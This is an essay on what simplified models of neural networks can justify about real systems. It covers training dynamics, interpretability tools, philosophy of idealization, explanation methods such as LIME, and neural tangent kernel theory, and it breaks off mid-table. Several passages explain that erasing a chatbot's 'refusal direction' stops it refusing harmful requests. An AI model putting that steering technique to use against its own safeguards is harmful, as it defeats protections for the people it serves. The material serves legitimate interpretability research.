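# What idealized models of neural networks can and cannot warrant about their behavior

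## Neural networks, simplified descriptions, and the claims drawn from them

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognizers and most other current artificial intelligence. An idealized model of a neural network is a simplified description that is false of the real network in some known respect. Researchers use such models because a full description is too large to reason with. For example, they describe networks as if they had infinitely many neurons, or as if a few directions inside them determined everything they do. The conclusions they draw about real systems range from modest (this could happen) to very strong (this system will never help anyone build a weapon). A description's *target* is the real network, or class of networks, that it is meant to inform us about. Its *warrant* is what someone can justifiably claim about the target from the description, given the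 evidence for it.

### What a network computes, and how training sets it

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each neuron in it multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a *weight*, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, commonly "output zero if the sum is negative, otherwise output the sum". With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs 0. Many neurons side by side form a layer, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. The neurons' outputs on a particular input are called *activations*. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

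Most chatbots run on a kind of network called a transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer reads the running list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write the list after layer ℓ as

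h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the starting list, the attention parts (Attn) carry information between positions in the text, and the MLP parts (ordinary layers of neurons) transform it at each position. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. At the end the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A refusal is a run of such tokens: "I can't help with that."

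Training sets the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture (the layout of the layers), data, a task, and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing on the data. The learning rule starts from random weights, works out how the loss would change with each of them, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

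θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. A chatbot first goes through a very long stretch of this on predicting the next token of ordinary text. Later rounds favor helpful answers, and refusals where a request is harmful. Nobody writes a rule for refusing. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that come out of it.

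A large network's weights can be public and still be too numerous for a person to read. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model for anyone to download (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). Reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

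The numbers in a network are hard to interpret mainly because they come without labels, not because they take so long to read. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as do the larger attention units, so the parts that designers named don't correspond neatly to separate functions. Even small networks can be hard to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by using Fourier transforms, in effect turning numbers into waves, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, because one can record every weight, activation and loss value and still not know what their interaction will produce. That seems right, and since researchers already have complete access to these values, better access will not remove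 the need for simplified descriptions.

### Describing a class of networks, or one trained network

Some simplifications change the network itself to make the mathematics solvable. Theorists let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity, remove the nonlinear activation functions, or train a small network on a toy task such as modular addition. The result describes a class of networks rather than any particular one.

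The network without bends, a *deep linear network*, makes a plain example. However many layers it has, it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, which rules out anything like a chatbot. Its training is still interesting. Take the smallest case, two weights in a row, so that the output is w₂w₁x, and let the task be to match y = sx. Write u for the product w₂w₁. If the weights start out small and equal, the steps are tiny, the loss is half the average squared error and the inputs have unit variance, then the learning rule makes u follow

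du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The product sits near zero, rises quickly, and levels off at s. Starting from u = 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 1.3 when s = 3, but only at time 3.5 when s = 1. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger deep linear networks separate into many independent equations much like this one, provided that the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the task. These networks therefore learn the strong patterns in the data before the weak ones. Simon and colleagues report that this closely mirrors ordinary networks, which often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. How much can be concluded from this resemblance is disputed. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) objects that such theory frequently relies on stylized models and limits that differ from the most advanced systems.

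Other simplifications keep a trained network as it is and describe what happens inside it in simpler terms. A plain example is the *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) ran 32 requests that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones through a chatbot, recorded the residual stream at a fixed layer and token, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. They then scaled the difference to length one, which gives a direction r in a space of several thousand dimensions. Replacing an activation x by x − (x·r)r removes its component along r and tends to stop the chatbot from refusing harmful requests. Replacing x by x + αr, with α a positive number, pushes the activation further along r and tends to make the chatbot refuse harmless requests.

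A direction like this is one candidate for a *feature*, meaning a property of the input that a network represents, or the pattern of activity that represents it. Barez and colleagues ask two things of a feature: its activity should predict the presence of the property, and changing that activity should change the behavior that goes with it. Two further tools look for many features at once, or for the connections between parts:

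- A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Training minimizes ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the dictionary and z says how much of each item to use. The squared term penalizes a bad reconstruction, and the other term penalizes using much of anything, which leaves most entries of z at zero.
- A *circuit* is a part of the network's computation, drawn as a graph. Its nodes are components or features, its edges show what feeds into what, and together they contribute to some behavior. The best-known case is a pair of attention heads (single attention units) that cooperate so that a model can learn from patterns earlier in the same text.

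### Saying something false, and leaving something out

All of these descriptions leave out nearly everything, but not all of them say something false. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, draws the line there. An *abstraction* omits detail and remains literally true. An *idealization* treats a thing as having features that it clearly does not have, for the sake of simplicity. A biologist who tracks only the frequencies of one gene's variants is abstracting; adding that the population is infinite is idealizing. The same model can do both, about different features. *Models in Science*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry by Frigg and Hartmann, gives the solar system of classical mechanics as a case: it ignores most properties of the planets and also makes them perfect spheres. (Philosophers divide idealizations further, into Galilean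 ones, which someone expects to undo later, and minimal ones, which keep only what is supposed to matter.)

In mathematics, it is easy to cross from abstraction to idealization without noticing. Someone who wants to leave friction out of an equation of motion usually ends up with an equation for a world that has none. The same thing happens with descriptions of trained networks. "This activation has a component of 4.2 along r" is true but very incomplete. "The chatbot refuses whenever the component along r exceeds 3" is an idealization, because it assumes that no other direction affects refusal. An SAE's list of active features is an abstraction as long as the reconstruction error is still accounted for. It becomes an idealization when the reconstruction replaces the activation in the network, because this sets the error to zero. A deep linear network, by contrast, is an idealization from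 the start, and researchers generally recognize it as one.

Godfrey-Smith also describes two mistakes that go with these habits. One is to infer from a compact description's usefulness that there is nothing more to the system. The other is to mistake a summary for an extra part of the machinery. The second mistake is easy to make with a refusal direction, which is a difference between two averages over 64 prompts but which people readily call a switch. That name has some basis, because intervening on the direction does change what the chatbot writes. Whether that makes it *the* switch depends on what kind of claim one is making.

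### Six kinds of claim

People draw six kinds of claims from simplified descriptions. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, roughly in order of how much evidence each needs, and illustrates each with a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | The example of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A behavior is possible | A network trained on text can come to refuse harmful requests |
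| Tendency | Networks of this kind tend to show it | Chatbots with the usual safety training tend to refuse them |
| Average-case | An averaged quantity takes this value | This chatbot refuses 95% of the harmful requests in this collection |
| Mechanism | This network works by this mechanism | This chatbot refuses because activity along r crosses a threshold |
| Out-of-distribution | It will do this on new kinds of input | It will also refuse in languages and disguises that nobody tested |
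| Worst-case | It will never do that on any input in a set | It will comply with no harmful request of up to 1,000 tokens |

A single example is enough to show that something is possible, and a model can supply that example without resembling anything real. The textbook equations for predators and prey do not accurately describe any actual population, but they show how numbers could rise and fall in cycles. *Models in Science* classifies such cases as "how-possibly explanations". Similarly, a toy network that refuses by means of a single threshold would show that a threshold is enough to produce refusals, but not whether any chatbot contains one.

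Claiming a tendency among networks requires a sample of them. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge, such as when a question is about a person who does not exist. In each of six models they computed a direction for each kind of refusal and measured the cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the layer where the directions agreed best, the cosine was between 0.70 and 0.79. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so the regularity is real. But the sample is narrow. It consists of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and a retrained version of each, and the researchers kept only prompts on which all six refused or answered as intended. They found the same pattern in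 two more recent models, but a network with 2.8 trillion weights is still hundreds of times larger than any of the original six.

An average-case claim is about a particular collection of inputs, and the choice of collection can determine the result. Joad and colleagues tested their interventions on 200 prompts: 50 harmful ones that the chatbot refused, 50 harmful ones that it answered, and the same split for harmless prompts. The refusal rate on harmful prompts was therefore exactly 50% before any intervention. This design is sensible because it leaves room for the rate to rise or fall, but the 50% doesn't measure how the chatbot behaves when the public uses it. Most deep learning theory aims at average-case claims. Simon and colleagues describe the field as preferring accurate average-case predictions to rigorous worst-case bounds.

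Claims that the refusal direction is the mechanism of refusal are hard to support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If an activation predicts refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activation changes refusal, they can say that it does so under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism. Experiments by Joad and colleagues support this caution. They computed eleven directions from different kinds of refusal, over-refusal and other non-compliance. In the model they mapped, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet pushing activations along any of the eleven raised refusals in nearly the same way, on harmful and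 harmless prompts alike. Because clearly different directions all have this effect, the effect cannot identify one of them as the mechanism. Erasing the safety direction was more informative, because refusals on safety grounds collapsed while the model still refused requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities about 30% to 50% of the time. So r is useful for controlling refusal, but much of what produces refusal lies outside it.

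An input is *out of distribution* when it differs systematically from those used to build or test a description. A description that was accurate on the original inputs can fail on such an input. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's activations, prompts that call for a knowledge refusal from matched prompts that do not. It was right about 95% of the time, but on safety refusals its accuracy fell to between 58% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. More testing on knowledge refusals would not have revealed this weakness. A classifier trained on safety refusals was less accurate on the kind it was trained on (82% to 86%), but did almost as well on knowledge refusals (80% to 86%). Inputs can also be out of distribution because they are in another language. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the original result on the refusal direction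 came from English.

Worst-case claims are the only ones that a single input can refute. A chatbot that refuses 99.9% of harmful requests will still comply with a thousand out of a million, and people who want it to comply will not pick their requests at random. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts just 20 tokens long. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent, so they rely on the study of mechanisms to verify absence. For a description such as r to support the claim that a network never complies, it would have to cover every route by which the network could come to comply, including the ones that nobody has found yet.

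## Identifying the kind of idealization

Every idealization is false of its target somewhere, so finding a falsehood in one does not settle whether to rely on it. It helps to ask what is false, why someone introduced the falsehood, and what would justify it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares two cases in which the answers differ. Physicists still use the ideal gas law of 1834, which treats gas particles as if they never interacted. In a thin, hot gas, those interactions hardly affect the pressure. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. The 5-kilometer limit saved computation, but it distorted the comparison people were drawing between roads and farms by shifting blame from highways to farms, and it did not last.

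It is often hard to tell from a model alone why it makes a false assumption. Mäki, in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, sorts idealizations by whether they concern negligibility, applicability, tractability or early-step status. Someone who sets friction to zero may mean that friction is negligible here, that the model applies only where friction is negligible, that the mathematics is too hard otherwise, or that zero is a first step toward a better value. The equation is the same in all four cases. A theorist who assumes a network is infinitely wide could likewise mean any of the four, and each would need a different defense.

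### Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization

The philosopher Ernan McMullin described *Galilean idealization* in 1985. It is a distortion that makes a problem tractable, and McMullin's condition for it, as *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* reports, is that scientists can replace the falsehood, at least in principle, as science progresses. A body of unit mass falling through thin air, an example from Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, shows what replacing it involves. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k the friction coefficient, the speed v obeys

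dv/dt = g − kv,

and a body that starts from rest has the speed

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Ignoring air resistance leaves only the term gt. With g = 9.8 and k = 0.1, this gives a speed of 9.8 meters per second after one second, while the exact speed is 9.33. Restoring the next term gives 9.31. But the correction helps only while it is small. After 20 seconds, the exact speed is 84.7, while gt alone gives 196 and the two-term formula gives zero.

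Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) describes two kinds besides Galilean idealization. *Minimalist idealization* keeps only the factors that make a difference to the behavior in question. *Multiple-models idealization* uses several models, which may contradict one another, for different aspects of the target. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014) stresses that each kind has its own justification, so a description that fails by one standard can still meet another.

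The minimalist standard owes most to Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealization marks a factor as irrelevant. Modelers remove or distort factors as long as what remains still entails the event they want to explain. The ideal gas law sets the interactions between particles to zero. Physicists know this value is wrong, and a competent user takes it to mean that interactions don't matter to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. As Sullivan explains, physicists can check this by deriving a longer equation with extra terms for the interactions. Those terms contribute almost nothing in a hot gas at low pressure, but they matter at high pressure, where physicists switch to another law. Physicists could use the longer equation at low pressure too, but it would hide which factors make the difference.

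Putting the omitted factor back tests both Galilean and minimalist idealizations. The prediction should become noticeably more accurate if the idealization is Galilean, but hardly change if it is minimalist. Suppose a theorist concludes that ordinary networks learn strong patterns before weak ones for the same reason that the deep linear network does. This is a minimalist claim because it treats the missing nonlinear functions as irrelevant to the order of learning. If putting them back changed the order, the claim would be wrong, even if the new prediction were more accurate.

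Some philosophers think these standards are incomplete. Robert Batterman, Collin Rice and Marc Lange allow a model to omit details for mathematical rather than causal reasons. Wayne argues in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* that idealizations can explain something even when they fail the usual tests for harmlessness.

Multiple-models idealization needs a different defense, since nobody expects any single model in the set to be right. Chemists use both valence bond and molecular orbital models of molecules, although the two rest on incompatible assumptions. Using several models is justified because no one model can be as accurate, general and simple as its users would like. A result that appears in several models with different false assumptions also gains some support, because it is less likely to depend on any one of those assumptions. But if the models disagree about what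 a user wants to know, and there is no rule for weighing them against each other, the user can pick the one with the most convenient answer.

### Approximations and idealizing systems

Norton's distinction between approximation and idealization cuts across these kinds. An *approximation* is an inexact description of the target. An *idealization*, in Norton's narrower sense, is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. Norton also calls this an *idealizing system*, which avoids confusion with the broader sense of idealization. For a body falling in thin air, v = gt is an approximation. A body of the same mass falling in a vacuum is an idealizing system, and it obeys v = gt exactly.

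Moving from the formula to the vacuum brings in a whole object, with properties that nobody has compared with the target's. A body in a vacuum goes on gaining speed forever, for example, while the body in air levels off at g/k, or 98 meters per second with the numbers above. The risk is greater when the idealizing system comes from a limit. Norton illustrates this with three shapes and the ratio of their surface area to their volume:

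- *The capsule.* A cylinder of radius 1 and length a, with a half-sphere on each end, has area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the ratio approaches 2. An infinite cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealizing system for a very long capsule.
- *The growing sphere.* A sphere of radius r has a ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero. Yet there is no infinite sphere, because all its points would have to lie infinitely far from its center and no point in space does. Zero is a good approximation for large spheres, but it is not the ratio of any object.
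- *The stretched sphere.* A unit sphere stretched in one direction, until it reaches a distance a on each side of its center, has volume 4πa/3 and an area that approaches π²a. The ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself approaches an infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

Using the cylinder to estimate the surface-to-volume ratio of a very long stretched sphere would give an answer 15% too low, and further stretching would not reduce the error. The stretched sphere tapers, and its thinner parts have more surface for their volume. Halfway from the middle to the tip, its radius is 0.87 times the radius at the middle, however long it gets. The ratio depends on the whole shape, so the error remains even though the middle comes to look like a cylinder.

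Infinite networks can mislead in a similar way. In some infinite-width limits, each weight moves less and less during training as the network gets wider, but the output still changes by a fixed amount because so many weights move together. Someone who pictured an infinite network with motionless weights would wrongly conclude that it learns nothing. Norton describes worse cases in physics, such as chains of masses and springs. Every finite chain conserves energy, but an infinite one can start moving by itself. Norton notes that physicists deal with such conflicts by changing the infinite system to match the finite ones. It makes sense to treat networks the same way, since every real network is finite.

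The limit can be useful even if no infinite object exists. Norton imagines particles with the potential f_n(x) = (x/L)^(2n), where n is a finite whole number. As n grows, these curves approach a function that is 0 inside the distance L and infinite outside it. With n = 1,000, the value is about 0.000000002 at 0.99L and over 400 million at 1.01L. Every curve is smooth, but "there is a jump at L" is an excellent approximation for large n. A claim that a chatbot refuses above a sharp threshold could be right in the same way. Supporting it would require measuring how steeply refusals rise, but would not require arguing that the network contains a perfect switch.

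### The dispute over false explanations

Philosophers have argued most directly about idealized descriptions of AI when discussing *post-hoc explanations*, which use a second, simpler model to account for the decisions of a complicated one. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) uses a method called LIME as its main example. To explain why a model rejected a loan application, LIME generates many variants of the application, with slightly different income or debt, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to those decisions, giving most importance to the variants closest to the real application. The features with the largest coefficients make up the explanation. In one case, LIME revealed that a model for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background.

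The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using such explanations for high-stakes decisions and instead use models simple enough to understand directly. According to Sullivan, Rudin objects to the explanations because they "must be wrong". Fleisher explains that some error is unavoidable because if the simple model reproduced every decision of the complicated one, nobody would need the complicated one. Rudin adds that simple models, such as small decision trees, are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

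Fleisher grants that LIME's model works differently from the original and sometimes gives different answers. What Fleisher denies is that a model with these two defects probably gives no significant understanding. Successful scientific models have the same defects. Vampire bats share blood with bats that failed to feed, and biologists explain this with a model of repeated exchanges in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are wildly false, but they let the model isolate the long-term benefit of returning favors. LIME, in Fleisher's view, resembles such models in three respects:

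- It is simple enough to follow.
- It marks some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero.
- It concentrates on small changes to one input, because those are the changes that interest the person affected.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a false explanation cannot help. It does not show that LIME's explanations are good, and Fleisher does not claim that it does. Different methods often name different features as most important for the same decision, and some methods are easy to manipulate. The comparison with physics is also incomplete, because physicists know roughly at which pressures the ideal gas law becomes inaccurate, while a rejected applicant cannot tell whether their LIME report is a bad one. According to Sullivan, the best method in one comparison only approached 85% agreement with the model it was meant to explain. Such a method could help an engineer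 look for common faults and still give thousands of applicants a wrong account of their own cases. Rudin's objection is therefore strongest for high-stakes individual decisions, which were its intended target, while Fleisher's reply works best as an argument against a general ban.

### Sullivan's steps for spotting a deceptive explanation

Sullivan addresses the dispute with a procedure called SIDEs (separating idealizations from deceptive explanations), which starts with the purpose of the explanation. A bank might want to explain why its model rejected an applicant, or to tell the applicant what to change next time. These purposes can conflict. If the applicant's race was the largest factor, an honest explanation has to include it, but advice on what to change cannot. The advice may leave race out as long as nobody presents the advice as the reason for the decision.

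What an explanation has to match also depends on its purpose. An explanation of why the model rejected someone only has to match the model, but advice about what that person should change has to match the world as well. Someone who raises their income may change other things in their life too, and a method that varies each feature on its own ignores this.

Next comes the *idealization practice*, meaning the kind of idealization and the argument for using it. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that LIME and similar methods aim at minimalist idealization, since they are supposed to pick out the features that made the difference. The *ideals and rules* step turns that aim into a test. Let b be the original model and e the explanation. Sullivan considers three rules:

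- *Map* requires b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination* requires b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of input features and Y is any group of features that e treats as irrelevant. Removing them must leave the decision as it was.
- *Prob* relaxes either rule, so that it only has to hold with a probability above some threshold t.

An explanation can pass map even if it reaches the right answers for the wrong reasons. Elimination tests the reasons, but someone has to check it again for each decision. Prob is more useful to an engineer looking for common faults than to a person who wants the actual reason for one decision. Sullivan finds that LIME and a related method, SHAP, fail map, and doubts that 80% agreement would be enough even for the relaxed version. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination, but other researchers had built models whose most important feature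 stayed hidden from both methods, which suggests that the methods do not reliably find what makes the difference.

The last step concerns the explanation that users see. Physicists know where the ideal gas law is false, but most people who receive an explanation from a bank or a hospital don't know that it comes from a simplified model, so an idealization can mislead them even if it passes every technical test.

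The same steps apply to the refusal direction. If the purpose is to make a chatbot refuse more often, it is enough that pushing activations along the direction does so. If the purpose is to explain refusals, everything outside the direction would have to be irrelevant, and it isn't, because some refusals remain after the direction is removed. The procedure does not determine the threshold t or the right purpose, so two people can apply it carefully and still disagree, though they would know whether they disagree about the threshold, the purpose or both.

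### Usefulness without resemblance

Sullivan suggests that methods which fail as minimalist idealizations might succeed as part of a set of several models. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, instead values simple surrogate models for what people can do with them. These surrogates are small decision trees and lists of rules that approximate a whole model, not just one decision. On this account, a user understands a model through a decision tree if the tree helps that user predict what would happen under different conditions and act on the answer. Páez argues that the surrogates are not Galilean idealizations, because putting back everything they omit would only recreate the model that nobody could understand. Nor are they minimalist, because many different trees can be equally accurate, and they can't all contain the one true set of factors.

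Researchers can therefore test understanding, but they rarely do. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers on *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what change would have reversed a decision. Only 36 of those papers included a user study. A useful explanation must still be accurate. A user who finds the tree helpful but makes wrong predictions about other conditions has not understood the model.

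Páez also says that there is no ground truth against which to judge the stand-ins, which seems too strong. Many trees fit the model's outputs equally well, so researchers cannot choose between them by comparing outputs alone. But researchers with access to the original model can still change its inputs or internal activity and see which changes affect its outputs.

One of Páez's examples supports Rudin instead. In a study of pretrial release based on 165,000 cases, a checklist with two features (age and past failures to appear in court) did about as well as a complicated model with 64. Someone with such a checklist can use it to make the decision and does not need it to explain the complicated model.

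Neuroscience raises more basic doubts. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, a summary of the book *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta argues that scientists simplify mainly to isolate the causes that people can use for prediction and control. On this view, which Chirimuuta calls *haptic realism* after the active sense of touch, scientists gain knowledge by handling and reshaping things, and no science describes them exactly as they are in themselves. Scientists best understand objects that people have made easier to understand, such as specially bred laboratory animals. Neuroscientists now use artificial networks as substitutes for brains, although the makers of those networks do not understand them well either.

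If researchers choose simplifications because they help with control, success at control is weak evidence that a simplification is accurate. This caution applies to steering experiments such as those on refusal. Chirimuuta's wider doubt applies less well to artificial networks than to brains, because nobody has a complete record of a brain to compare a model with, while anyone with a network's weights can run it, replace part of it with the simplified version, and measure the difference on any chosen input.

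### Four descriptions of networks

A *linearized network* replaces the network's output f by its value at the starting weights θ₀ plus a first-order correction:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The linearized model falsely assumes that the features stay fixed while the weights change, and theorists accept this because it lets them solve the equations of training. As with the falling body, the formula is the start of a series, so the natural defense is the Galilean one that the next terms can be restored. The formula approximates a real network near its starting point. It also defines an idealizing system, since researchers can build the linearized network and train it separately, as Lee and colleagues did in 2019 for image classifiers. Diaz-Rodriguez, in *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, uses their experiment to show that the idealization predicts a close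 match between the two networks early in training, which improves with width and fades as the features move. Conclusions about which features a fully trained network has learned should therefore not rest on the linearized network.

The *toy model of superposition* is a small network that Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in 2022. It must compress many features into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When each feature is rarely active, the network learns to store more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. Almost everything about this network is false of a chatbot. The researchers chose its features, and its only task is to copy its input. In Norton's terms it is purely an idealizing system, and nothing guarantees in advance that its properties describe a chatbot even roughly. It is enough to show that such storage is possible.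 To conclude that a large network stores features the same way, someone would have to defend the toy model as a minimalist idealization, by showing that rare features and a shortage of dimensions produce the same effect in the large network despite all the other differences. The Galilean defense is not available, because no known series of corrections leads from this network to a chatbot.

A *principal-component summary* keeps the few directions along which a network's activations vary most. The statement "These ten directions contain 90% of the variance" is an abstraction if it is literally true. Treating the remaining 10% as zero is an idealization. The average error of this approximation to the activations is known exactly, which is an advantage over most other descriptions. But a direction with little variance can still strongly affect behavior. Suppose that activations vary along two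 perpendicular directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and that the next layer uses only the sign of the activation along the second. The first principal component keeps 99% of the variance and loses everything that affects the output. To defend the summary as minimalist, researchers would have to remove the low-variance directions from the network and check that the behavior of interest stays the same.

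A *sparse-autoencoder decomposition* is exact only if it keeps the reconstruction error, e = h − Dz. People who explain a network's behavior by listing the active dictionary items usually leave out e, and often the weakly active items too, to make the description readable. They normally want to make the minimalist claim that the listed features produced the behavior and the rest made no difference. Putting e back makes the description more accurate but not more informative, because e is as hard to read as the original activation, so it does not work as a Galilean correction. Sullivan's elimination rule fits better. Researchers can delete the error and the supposedly irrelevant items, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the list is sufficient for those inputs. Páez's point about equally good stand-ins still applies. When two dictionaries pass equally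 well but divide the activation into different features, the test does not show that either set is the one the network uses.

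## Restoring what was left out of infinitely wide and linearized networks

To defend a linearized or infinitely wide network as a Galilean idealization, a theorist has to show that the omitted terms can be restored and that restoring them changes the answer smoothly. Neural networks are a good test case because researchers know the full system exactly and can write down every term they drop.

### From a Taylor expansion to kernel regression

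The formula for the linearized network is the beginning of a Taylor series in δ = θ − θ₀, the change in the weights since the start of training:

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·δ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ + …

Here H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. Linearizing drops the term containing H(x) and every term after it. The resulting model is linear in the weights, but it can still be a very complicated function of the input x because the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is one. The entries of that gradient are the fixed features, and training only changes how much each one contributes to the output.

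In the two-weight network with output w₂w₁x, there is just one term to omit. If both weights start at a and change by δ₁ and δ₂, then

w₂w₁ = a² + a(δ₁ + δ₂) + δ₁δ₂,

and linearizing drops δ₁δ₂. That can be a serious loss. When the product starts at 0.001 and has to reach 3, the full network gets halfway at time 1.3 and the linearized one at time 346. Small weights have small gradients. In the full network the gradients grow along with the weights, but in the linearized network they stay as small as they were at the start.

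In exchange, the equations of training become solvable. Suppose that the training examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and the steps are tiny. The learning rule then moves the weights by

dδ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀).

To find how the output changes at some input x, multiply both sides by ∇f(x; θ₀):

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

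The equation no longer contains the weights. The function K is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. It measures how far a training step on x′ moves the output at x. For the two-weight network it is 2a²xx′, which is why the small value of a made training so slow.

Now collect the errors on the training examples in a list r, and the kernel's values for every pair of examples in a matrix **K**. The errors obey dr/dt = −**K**r, so they split into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of **K**, and each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own rate. A pattern with eigenvalue 10 loses half its error by time 0.07, while one with eigenvalue 0.1 takes until time 6.9. If **K** is invertible and training runs to the end, the output at a new input is

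f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ**K**⁻¹(y − f₀),

where k(x) lists the kernel's values between x and each training example, y lists the targets, and f₀ stands for the outputs before training. Statisticians know this formula as kernel regression. It predicts a new case from old ones according to how similar they are. Usually a person chooses the measure of similarity, but here the architecture and the starting weights determine it.

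### What the kernel predicts and what it misses

An explicit formula lets theorists calculate the expected error on new data before training. Simon and colleagues report that such calculations are accurate for arbitrary targets if they account for the structure of the inputs. Linearized networks also reproduce *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as a model grows.

Finite networks can come close to the kernel's predictions. In the experiments of *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which used networks with 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons per layer, wider networks tracked the infinite-width kernel more closely, their test errors approached the kernel's, and their weights moved less. A Galilean defense depends on this kind of smooth change. But these networks were scaled so that the kernel is the right limit, and many useful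 networks are not scaled that way.

The kernel's main failure is that its features never change. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but Simon and colleagues note that all definitions require at least that a network's activations on a given input change during training. In the infinitely wide linearized network, these activations don't change, so the kernel often overestimates how many training examples a real network needs. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 dimensions and the target is a cubic function of their position along a single direction. A network that learns features can find that direction first, leaving an easy one-dimensional problem. A kernel with no preferred direction has to account for about 167 million possible cubic terms. For targets like this, theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods.

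Linearizing a network also makes its squared-error loss convex, which removes the saddles and other complications that make real training difficult. So a theorem that linearized training always reaches zero error does not explain why ordinary training succeeds despite them.

The linear approximation can still be useful for large models. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that *fine-tuning*, the further training of an already trained language model, happens in a nearly linear regime. That would make sense if the original training had already produced suitable features and fine-tuning only reweighted them. The expansion then starts from the trained weights rather than the random ones, so it doesn't explain how the features arose.

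### Lazy and rich training

Whether the omitted terms matter depends on how far the weights have to move, which a single multiplier on the output can control. Suppose the two-weight network has output α(w₂w₁ − 1)x and both weights start at 1, so that the output starts at zero. If the network is trained to output 3x, the weights stay equal and end at √(1 + 3/α).

| Multiplier α | Final value of each weight | Share of the learned output that comes from the omitted term |
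|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.57 | 70% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 30 | 1.05 | 2.4% |

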